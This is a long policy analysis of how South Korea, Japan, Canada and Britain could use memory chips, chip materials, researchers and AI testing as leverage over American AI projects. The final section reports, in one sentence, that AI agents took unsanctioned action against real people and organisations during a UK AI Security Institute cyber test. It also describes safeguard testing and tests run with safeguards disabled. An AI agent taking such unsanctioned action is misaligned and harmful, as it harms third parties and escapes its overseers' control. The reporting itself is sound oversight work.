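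Little capacity is left to buy. Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that long-term agreements are tying up a growing share of the world's DRAM production. Counterpoint expects most of the large new plants to open only in 2028. In September, 卜 reported a Korean brokerage's estimate that Samsung and SK hynix held less than ten days' stock of memory chips.

### How much Micron could replace

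If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, Micron could turn wafers meant for phones and computers into HBM. The table below shows a rough scenario in which Korean deliveries stop at the start of 2027, with the world's 2026 DRAM wafer capacity set at 100. HBM uses about 20 of that now, and a Samsung executive expects nearly 30 next year. Micron earns about a fifth of DRAM revenue, so the scenario gives it a fifth of the wafers. The remaining figures are guesses based on the assumption that Washington pushes Micron to put HBM first.

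| | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Planned HBM wafers, all suppliers | 30 | 50 |
| Korean part of the plan, now lost | 24 | 40 |
| Micron's total DRAM wafers | 21 | 32 |
| Share of them used for HBM | 50% | 65% |
| Micron's HBM wafers | 10.5 | 21 |
| HBM available, as a share of the plan | 35% | 42% |
| Korean loss covered by extra Micron output | 19% | 27% |

Micron could therefore cover about a fifth of the loss in one year and a little over a quarter in three. It might do worse, because stacking needs its own machines and trained staff, and every new production line has to pass customers' tests.

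Nvidia could stretch the supply by using less memory in each accelerator. It has already asked both Korean companies for more eight-layer HBM4, according to *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026). An eight-layer stack has a third less capacity than a twelve-layer one but runs at the same speed, because it has the same number of data lines. Nvidia planned up to a terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, due in late 2027, but has tested samples with only 192 and 256 gigabytes, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). With less memory in each, customers would need more accelerators to hold the same model.

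If every accelerator switched from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer ones, there would be enough HBM for 53% of the planned accelerators after one year and 62% after three. With computing planned to grow 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing would be about 63% of the planned level after one year and 60% after three. If Micron supplied only the fifth of the HBM it had planned to and Nvidia kept using twelve-layer stacks, the stock would be 52% of the planned level after one year and 25% after three. Losing Taiwan would leave 44% after one year, so a Korean cut would do serious damage, but noticeably less than losing Taiwan.

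Micron protects a single AGI project even better than it protects the industry as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 15–20% of the world's AI computing, which is about the same as Micron's share of HBM. Washington could reserve Micron's whole output for the project and leave other customers short, including cloud companies in allied countries and South Korea's own data centres. The protection would weaken if the project came to need most of the world's new accelerators.

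The price formula of Clayton and colleagues gives another measure of what Micron, the American rival, is worth. For an input that is hard to replace (an elasticity of 2), withdrawing 80% of the supply makes it effectively five times as expensive. If Micron did not exist and minor suppliers made 1%, withdrawing the other 99% would make it a hundred times as expensive.

Until at least 2028, all HBM from Micron, the American supplier, will come from Taiwan and Japan, so South Korea's threat would be far stronger if Taiwan and Japan joined it.

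### Leverage that ends with the shortage

ASML will probably still be the only maker of EUV machines in the early 2030s, but a memory shortage is unlikely to last that long. Flash memory (NAND), which stores data even when the power is off, is a recent example of how quickly a shortage can end. NAND makers' revenue reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, around 400% higher than a year earlier, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). Prices then fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory* (2026).

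DRAM prices have not started to fall yet. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% this quarter and by at most 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

The shortage strengthens South Korea's position because it limits how Micron can respond to a Korean supply cut. If Micron had idle machines, it could run them, but in a shortage it has to take memory away from other customers. Because South Korea's companies have this competitor, the country's position will weaken as new plants open, even if they keep four fifths of the market.

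South Korea can still use temporary leverage to get things that arrive quickly, such as accelerators or a finished data centre. But it is a poor basis for a promise that Washington would have to keep in 2032. This distinction matters less if AGI arrives before the new plants open in 2028, because the shortage would then have lasted as long as South Korea needed it to.

Meanwhile, the companies are selling this leverage for money. Long-term contracts with price caps already cover about half of DRAM purchases, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). If the Korean government later wanted something other than money for the memory, it would have to make its companies break those contracts.

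### The New York plant and the Dalian licences

SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's flash memory plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China, for $9 billion. It took control shortly before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, though Washington at first exempted foreign-owned plants. Validated End User status allowed American suppliers to ship approved equipment to a named plant without applying for a licence each time.

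The Commerce Department widened SK hynix's exemption in 2023 but revoked it at the end of 2025, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). The department called such exemptions a "Biden-era loophole". Foreign chipmakers now need annual licences, which limit quantities and cover equipment for keeping a plant running but not for expanding or upgrading it.

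In 2026 SK hynix tried to trade investment in American factories for an exception that would let it bring more American equipment to Dalian. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York, with investment possibly reaching $100 billion over time. SK hynix argued that the extra revenue from Dalian would help pay for the New York plants, and it described the Dalian expansion as filling an empty room in an existing plant.

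Solidigm's executives met Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in late August, and he and his officials seemed keen on the investment. But after nearly ten meetings and several draft applications, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, still did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade plants in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department never formally refused. SK hynix also needed the Treasury to waive limits on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce.

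Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December, when the licences had still not been granted. Washington's delay was probably not the only cause. The county executive, Anthony Picente, said the company also faced the expiry of a federal tax credit at the end of the year, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). One person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the weaker flash market had contributed.

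The episode is still discouraging for Seoul. One of the two main suppliers of HBM offered Washington a very large factory, which the Trump administration says it wants, and could not get permission to equip an empty room in Dalian. Nothing in the reported talks linked Dalian to HBM supplies, so the failure is weak evidence of what an explicit threat would achieve. SK hynix was also asking for help in China, where American officials are least willing to make concessions. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks placing heavy costs on companies whose cooperation it needs. Chinese state media have made the same complaint and urged Korean chipmakers to resist.

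The licences also give Washington a way to respond to any Korean threat. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a large part of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants rely on American equipment and parts, and their permission to import these must now be renewed every year. In early November SK hynix was still negotiating the 2027 licence for its Dalian plant. If South Korea withheld HBM, the Commerce Department could let the licences lapse. Even without a dispute, the ban on upgrades will gradually make the plants less competitive.

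Washington has also made it harder for South Korea to sell its HBM outside the United States. Since December 2024, the US government has used the foreign direct product rule to keep HBM from Chinese buyers, who would otherwise be the obvious customers for stacks that American companies did not receive.

### What Seoul has asked for

In its main bargain with the second Trump administration, made in 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15% and promised chip tariffs no worse than those any comparable exporter faces, which in practice means Taiwan.

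In November 2025 the Trump administration also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and backed a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. South Korea had wanted both for years. An ally can therefore win strategic rights from this administration, but South Korea did so with investment and defence spending and did not threaten to withhold memory.

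South Korea's requests on AI have been more modest. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean companies. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 650,000 H100s, or 3% of all AI computing power sold by the end of that year. The same month, Samsung and SK signed letters of intent with OpenAI to supply up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month and to work on data centres in South Korea. In 2026 SK Group and Nvidia agreed to a $500 billion partnership that includes joint development of HBM.

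These are commercial arrangements, and South Korea pays for the processors. They put computing power on Korean soil, so Washington would find it hard to take back. But they give Seoul no vote in an American project and no secure right to use that project's models.

### The five tests applied

| Test | Result for South Korea |
|---|---|
| Replacement time | Probably more than five years for most of the volume, though Micron and smaller stacks would soften the loss |
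| Delay | Weeks for packaging lines, six to nine months for AI computing |
| Relative loss | Modest if the dispute stays within HBM, much greater for South Korea if it spreads |
| Control | Strong over plants in South Korea, but they use American tools, and SK hynix needs Taiwanese base dies |
| Continuing need | Yes, since every new accelerator needs new stacks |

Unusually, Samsung and SK hynix could hold back some HBM at little or no loss while ordinary memory is so scarce, because they could use the wafers to make ordinary DRAM and sell it elsewhere. Stopping all HBM would be riskier, because it would add about a fifth to the supply of ordinary DRAM and push its price down. Bernstein estimates that HBM earned the two companies about $16 billion in the third quarter, an eighth of their $128 billion of DRAM revenue. American retaliation could also threaten the other $112 billion, and South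 Korea relies on American troops for its defence against the North.

A threat to withhold a little memory therefore suits Seoul better than an embargo. Seoul could ask for one in twenty accelerators made with Korean memory to go to data centres in South Korea, at the normal price. At Rubin's current rate of production, and with Korean memory in four fifths of the accelerators, that would be about 2,900 accelerators a month. If a month's accelerators failed to arrive, South Korea could deliver less memory the next month. Neither side would have much at stake in any one month, so the threat would be easier to believe. South Korea would gain computing power but still have no say over what the American project builds.

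## Japanese chip materials and tools

Japan mostly supplies liquids, films, cloth and silicon wafers that add very little to the price of a chip. But chipmakers cannot work without them, and Japanese companies have 90% or more of the market for several. Japan restricted exports of three such materials to South Korea in 2019, which provides direct evidence of how much leverage these materials give Japan in a dispute.

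### Five inputs for AI chips

In this table, "probably" marks an estimate, and the figures for wafers are also rough.

| Input | Japanese share | Customers' stocks | Time to qualify a substitute | Nearest non-Japanese source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | 90–95% | Weeks to several months | About a year, longer for the newest chips | Dongjin Semichem (South Korea), DuPont and Lam Research (US) |
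| Insulating film for substrates | Over 95% | Probably weeks | More than a year | Small producers in Taiwan and China |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | About 90% | Probably weeks | Probably a year or more | Taiwan Glass |
| Silicon wafers | About half | Often several months | Several months to a year | GlobalWafers (Taiwan) |
| Coating machines for EUV | Close to 100% | None, but machines last for years | Probably a year or more | Lam Research |

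EUV photoresist has to record a very fine pattern from few photons. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons, and they fall less evenly on the wafer. Resist makers adjust the chemistry to each chipmaker's process, which takes hundreds of test cycles for every chip generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold about 90% of the market, according to Digital Today, and TrendForce cites a figure of 95% for Japan as a whole. The smaller makers listed in MarketPublishers' *Global EUV Photoresists Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) include Dongjin, DuPont and Lam.

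Tokyo Electron makes the machines that spread the resist over the wafer, bake it and develop the pattern. Each one exchanges wafers with a lithography machine beside it, and an EUV machine would be useless without one. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, put Tokyo Electron's share of these machines for EUV at 100%, though that figure is a few years old. Lam has developed a resist that it deposits from vapour, which needs neither liquid resist nor the coating machine. A leading memory maker chose it for production in 2025. It is probably the best American alternative to both Japanese inputs, but most chipmakers still use liquid resist.

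The film and the cloth go into the substrate, the base that connects a packaged accelerator to its circuit board. Its core is resin reinforced with glass cloth. On each side of the core, the manufacturer builds up layers of copper wiring separated by insulating film. Ajinomoto makes almost all of this film, known as Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). AI processors need 12 to 20 of these layers, according to GII Research, and Counterpoint Research estimates that an advanced AI chip uses about ten times as much film as a PC chip.

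The cloth keeps the substrate from expanding much more than the silicon on top of it. If a substrate expands by three millionths more per degree than silicon, heating both by 200°C makes it grow 30 micrometres more over a length of 50 millimetres. The solder joints under a processor are only about 100 micrometres wide, so this can crack them or bend the package. Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes about 90% of the low-expansion cloth, known as T-glass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Taiwanese and Chinese companies have tried to copy it, but too little of their cloth is good enough.

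Some of the most likely challengers are also Japanese. Asahi Kasei entered the market for AI chip cloth in April 2026, DIGITIMES reported. The glassmaker AGC is developing its own insulating film and a solid glass core that could replace the resin and cloth, according to AGC's *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026). If these companies succeed, Nittobo and Ajinomoto will lose some of their power over customers, but the Japanese government will keep its power over them.

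Silicon wafers give Japan the least leverage of the five inputs, because companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea also make advanced wafers, and GlobalWafers opened a plant in Texas in 2025. Japan has a stronger position in masks. AGC and Hoya make most of the blank plates for EUV masks, and Lasertec is the only company selling machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light. But chipmakers could keep using the masks they have, so a cut in the supply of blanks or inspection machines would mainly delay new chip designs.

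### The shortages of 2026

A shortage of glass cloth was slowing the whole industry's growth in August, 小島 (2026) reported in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. Prices rose 20–30%, and delivery times for laminates containing the cloth went from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. Nvidia, several steps down the supply chain, approached Nittobo directly to reserve capacity. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have booked most of this year's premium cloth, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*.

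Nittobo was already planning to triple its capacity when its president said in August that "even this expansion will not be enough". In November it added ¥20 billion ($127 million) of investment, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, or growth of about 38% a year, according to Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. Wang (2026), *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, gives 2027 as the end of the shortage, but it could last longer if the number of wafers used for AI grows 50% a year, as in the Taiwanese scenario above, and packages keep getting bigger.

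Ajinomoto said in June that it could meet demand for ABF through 2030, according to Digital Today. That now looks optimistic, since by late August the company had decided to prioritize AI and other high-end products because ABF was in short supply (Song, 2026). Its next new site will not start operating until 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026).

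Both companies have been cautious about raising prices. Nittobo said in August that it had no further increases planned for T-glass, and Ajinomoto is prioritizing expansion over higher prices. Both may lose some revenue now, but judging by Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier stays hard to replace by limiting price increases.

There has so far been no serious shortage of photoresist, although the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March cut supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make the solvents in photoresist. Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East. Photoresist makers could buy solvents from South Korea or China, but Samsung and SK hynix would then have to requalify the photoresist, which typically takes about a year, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026).

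In May Keitaro Ohno, a lawmaker from Japan's ruling party, said the country was obtaining 80% of the naphtha it needed and using stocks to get by, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Economic Security and Mega Chokepoints* (2026). By July the disruption had raised costs but had not directly caused a chip shortage, Chiang (2026) reported in *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*. Tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit tungsten, was more vulnerable to disruption. Inventories were low, and its price jumped in June after a supply shock in Japan, according to Liang (2026) in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*.

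### Cheap to buy and cheap to store

A substrate maker that runs out of ABF, an insulating film, cannot use more copper instead, so the damage from a shortage depends little on the film's price. Fortune (2021) reported that executives from Intel, Nvidia and AMD had all warned of shortages that year, and that a lack of substrates made with ABF threatened to hold back production for years.

Because these materials cost so little, buyers could also insure cheaply against a cut by stockpiling them. World sales of ABF were $514 million in 2024, according to GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*, and Nittobo expects about $500 million of revenue this fiscal year from all its electronic materials. A year's supply of both would cost roughly $1 billion, or 0.12% of what the nine largest American and Chinese cloud companies expect to spend on capital investment in 2026.

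The obstacles to stockpiling are mostly practical. Photoresist usually keeps for six months to a year, even when refrigerated, so a chipmaker cannot build up several years' supply. ABF also needs cold storage. Glass cloth and silicon wafers keep better, but while Nittobo is short of capacity, stockpiling cloth takes it from substrate makers who could use it now. A stockpile also runs out sooner when demand is growing. If use grows by half each year, a year's supply at today's rate will last about ten months.

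### The 2019 restrictions on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced restrictions on exports of three materials to South Korea, which took effect three days later (Dumas, 2021, *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry*). The underlying dispute was over forced labour during the Second World War. A South Korean court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims, but Japan's government considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, cited national security and denied that the restrictions were retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post.

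Japan began requiring companies that had used bulk licences to get a separate licence for each contract, with details of the product and its final user, but it did not ban the exports. It also downgraded South Korea's trade status in August.

| Material | Main use | Japan's share of Korean imports, early 2019 | Japanese exports after the controls | Did Korea replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning chips | 44% | Fell by 88% | Largely |
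| Photoresist | Printing circuits | 92% | No lasting fall | No |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 94% | No clear fall | Not by 2020 |

The import shares come from CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). The export results come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), which compares Japan's monthly exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries, from 2017 to May 2021. Relative to those other exports, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell 87.9% by value and 97.5% by quantity. The average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold, so Japan was probably still sending mostly the purest grades, which are hardest to replace.

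Makioka and Zhang find no such drop for photoresist. The controls applied only to photoresist for EUV, which few Korean production lines used in 2019, and the trade figures combine it with all other photoresist, so a delay in the EUV grades could easily be hidden. In December 2019 Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for photoresist but kept the restrictions on the other two materials (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

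South Korea's chip plants kept running. The country's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but memory prices had started falling the year before, so the restrictions were probably not the main cause.

#### What South Korea replaced

The South Korean government increased subsidies for making the materials at home. It also complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would leave an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, but suspended that decision under American pressure. SoulBrain, a Korean chemical company, doubled its planned production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas form, according to ETNews.

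This replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride but may have created a new dependence on China. Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* reports that about 90% of the Korean suppliers' raw material now comes from there, although that figure needs better confirmation.

South Korea did not replace Japanese supplies of the other two materials. It imported more of both from Japan in 2020 than in 2019, partly because its chip industry was booming. Its photoresist imports from Belgium began to rise just after the controls, but the Japanese company JSR has a plant there, which probably supplied at least some of them. JSR also bought Inpria, an American maker of EUV resist in which Samsung and SK hynix had invested, according to Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*.

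#### How the dispute ended

Japan lifted the remaining restrictions on the three materials in March 2023, shortly after the South Korean government proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. It restored South Korea's trade status that July. Tokyo got something close to what it wanted on compensation, but only after three years and eight months and a change of president in Seoul, so the controls probably did little to bring this about.

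The episode is good evidence of what happens when a country restricts exports of a material that others can make. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea were still depressed in 2021. Its hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6%, which offset some of the loss, though part of that increase may have been bound for South Korea. The episode is much weaker evidence about photoresist, the strongest of the three chokepoints, because Japan never cut off the supply.

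### A policy of becoming indispensable

Japan's ruling party has since adopted the aims of strategic autonomy, which means depending less on other countries, and strategic indispensability, which means supplying things they cannot do without. Indispensability is meant to give those countries a reason to protect Japan's interests. EIJS (2026), a Stockholm institute for Japanese studies, says a party report on these aims contributed to the debate before the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The institute sees the law as mainly about resilience.

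The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Takaichi's Twin Challenges* describes a shift under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi from autonomy towards making Japan indispensable to allies. To increase this indispensability, the trade ministry, METI, supports investment and research in AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology, aerospace and defence. The Japanese state has also had a controlling interest in JSR, one of the main makers of EUV photoresist, since a state-backed fund bought the company for about ¥900 billion in 2024. *Japan reinvents industry policy to protect technologies and supply chains* (Sakamaki, 2025) reports that the government has urged companies to work with regulators before they let key technologies move abroad.

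Japan does not appear ever to have linked these materials to a say in American AI. Instead, in 2025 it pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, with the American president choosing the projects. The two countries split the proceeds equally up to an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%. In March 2026 the cable maker Furukawa Electric cited the investment agreement when it announced that it would spend up to ¥300 billion to triple its optical fibre capacity, largely for AI data centres (Japan IR, 2026). These investments will give Japan a financial return but no vote on how AI is developed.

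American companies seem to think that the Japanese government can influence supply. Apple's representatives met Japanese officials to ask for a larger share of Nittobo's production, according to Tom's Hardware. The government could have asked for something in return, but there is no sign that it did.

Japanese companies may be more willing to restrict supplies to China. After Beijing restricted rare earth exports, Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in China that it would cut their supply of ABF film by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). Ajinomoto was also short of the film at the time, so the cut may have been an ordinary business decision.

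### The five tests applied

| Test | Result for Japan |
|---|---|
| Replacement time | Probably three to five years for film, cloth and most EUV photoresist, less for wafers |
| Delay | About eight to 16 months for AI computing |
| Relative loss | Small in a dispute over materials alone, much greater for Japan if it spreads |
| Control | Strong over exports from Japan, weaker over Japanese companies' plants abroad |
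| Continuing need | Very strong for materials, weaker for machines |

The delay estimate assumes that photoresist stops arriving and chipmakers have one to six months of stock. Unfinished wafers would then delay production within about two months. The remaining steps add five to eight months, as in the Dutch case.

Japan's other advantage is the number of inputs it supplies. Liu and Turobov find that Japanese companies take part in many layers of the AI supply chain but provide only a few elements in each. If American companies had a 70% chance of replacing any one material within three years, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 17% chance of replacing all five materials in a group. Failing to replace even one could stop production. Tokyo would therefore have more leverage if it bargained over several materials together, though this would look much more hostile than a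 quiet request about one.

Japan's control is likely to weaken as its companies move production closer to their customers. JSR is building its first photoresist plant in Taiwan, and another in South Korea should open by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. Japanese export licences would not cover resist made at these plants, although they might cover ingredients shipped from Japan.

The most serious problem for Tokyo, as for Taipei and Seoul, is that it could lose more than Washington in a dispute, because it depends on American protection. Washington could also raise tariffs on cars, Japan's largest export to the United States.

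The United States needs continuing supplies from Japan more than from the Netherlands. A lithography machine can work for decades after delivery, but a chip plant uses up its photoresist within months, so Japan could keep enforcing a promise for as long as the United States had no substitute. An open threat would shorten that period by giving Washington a reason to pay for stockpiles and for alternatives such as Lam's dry resist. Tokyo would probably do better to ask for a modest right while American companies are competing for film and cloth. For example, it could offer them priority on new capacity in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Japanese users briefly lost access to two such models when Anthropic suspended them in June.

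## Canadian and British researchers and testing expertise

Canada and Britain have supplied some of the most important people in modern AI, but companies hired them, and neither government received a say in return. A government can't easily stop researchers from taking jobs abroad, as it can hold lithography machines or memory chips at the border until it gets the terms it wants. Britain does, however, directly employ the experts at its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

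### What the two countries have supplied

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their three-person company the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. In 2014 Google bought the London company DeepMind, reportedly for about £400 million.

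Counts of talent are rough. MacroPolo, an American think tank, ranked researchers by the papers they presented in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of its top 2%, roughly 57% worked in the United States, 12% in China and 8% in Britain. Those shares have probably shifted since, and they leave out much of the work at frontier companies, which now publish little of their most important research.

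Canada loses many of the people it trains. Zachary Spicer and colleagues found in 2018 that about two thirds of recent software engineering graduates from three leading Canadian universities had gone to work abroad. Researchers who move to the United States tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. Canadians and Britons face less suspicion there than Chinese researchers, so they have even less reason to leave.

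Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Researchers there work on the Gemini models with colleagues in California. London gives Google access to people who would rather not move to America. But Google owns the code and the model weights and provides the computing. If the London staff stopped work, Google would lose their judgement and experience but keep everything they had written down.

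DeepMind's founders once tried to get something like an enforceable share. They asked for an ethics board as a condition of selling to Google, and later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. By then the founders had sold the company and relied on Google for money and computers, so they had little left to withhold.

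The British government could do more about such a sale today. Since 2022 the National Security and Investment Act has let it block purchases of British AI companies or attach conditions to them. But an American company can still hire the staff one by one.

### Employers and researchers have more control than governments

The Dutch government can license each machine that ASML exports, but no official has to approve a researcher's change of job. The researcher's employer has more control over the move than the government does. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, while California courts generally do not. But the agreements protect Google, and the British government has no right to invoke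 them.

Researchers can also refuse to work on a project for their own reasons. Forethought points out that some might not want to help make the United States dominant. This is probably a better argument for an allied share than any ban, because a government does not need to stop people who leave out of conviction from going back. It is hard to know how many would leave. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, but Google did not end them, and most people who sign a letter do not resign.

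### Could an ally ban its citizens from American projects?

Forethought lists a ban among the threats the allies could make. A government could carry it out by stopping researchers from leaving the country or by making the work an offence.

Stopping researchers from leaving would be hard to defend in court. Canada and Britain have both ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which says that everyone may leave any country, including their own. The covenant allows limits that are set out in law and necessary for national security, and a government might argue that AGI qualifies. Canada's constitution also protects citizens' right to leave, and the clause that lets legislatures override some other rights does not apply to this one. Britain could more easily pass a ban on leaving, because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

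Making the work an offence has a recent precedent. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips without a licence, and some American staff stopped work at Chinese chip companies within days. But those staff could go home to plenty of similar jobs, while a Canadian at OpenAI would have to give up one of the best jobs in the field and return to a country with few like it. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and the United States would not make it a crime to work for OpenAI. The Canadian could therefore ignore the ban by staying in California, and Canada might lose the researcher for good.

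Google DeepMind would be another problem for Britain. If the ban covered only work done in the United States, the London staff could keep improving an American company's models. If it also covered London, the government would be closing the country's most important AI laboratory, and Google would offer jobs in California to many of the staff. Some might leave as soon as such a law was publicly debated.

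American visa policy keeps out some of the same people. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions to bring workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. For someone earning $1 million a year, that is about five weeks' pay. Leading researchers can also apply for a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap, and many Canadian professionals can work in the United States under the North American trade agreement. The fee is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a British graduate joining a start-up than for a researcher Google badly wants.

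Canada and Britain have mostly tried to attract researchers instead of restraining them. Canada's 2025 budget set aside up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, across all fields. In June 2025 Britain announced a £54 million fund with a similar purpose. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, each worth more than the whole British fund. Governments can pay to keep some people in universities, but they cannot outbid the American laboratories for the researchers those laboratories want most.

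### What the AI Security Institute tests

AISI, part of Britain's science department, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make chemical and biological weapons, how easily users can get past their safeguards, how well models persuade people, and whether models act against their users' intentions.

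AISI builds simulated computer networks for its cyber tests and lets a model attack them. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI then built a harder network with no planted weakness, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot disable these safeguards, so this kind of test depends on the developer's help.

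AISI's testing has also gone wrong. The institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and it tightened its security afterwards. Developers gained useful evidence of how their models behave, but a reluctant American official could also cite the incident as a reason to keep models away from British testers.

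The United States has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 it and AISI agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, and that year they jointly tested an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model before release. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. But CAISI is building its own relationships with developers, and by May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

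### How Washington interrupted British access

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI relies on the laboratories' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. In autumn 2026 the American government showed how easily it could interfere with this arrangement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
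|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model |
| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision |

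The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, because "they're American companies". The White House did not need a new law to make this request. It has also taken over deciding which organisations can join the companies' early-access programmes, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House describes participation as voluntary.

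Britain regained access 17 days after the Politico report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for the country. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described it as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, and mentioned no British threat or concession. The quick reversal suggests Washington sees some value in British testing, or at least little harm in it. But even a short interruption matters, because a tester who sees a model only after its release can no longer influence whether or how the company releases it.

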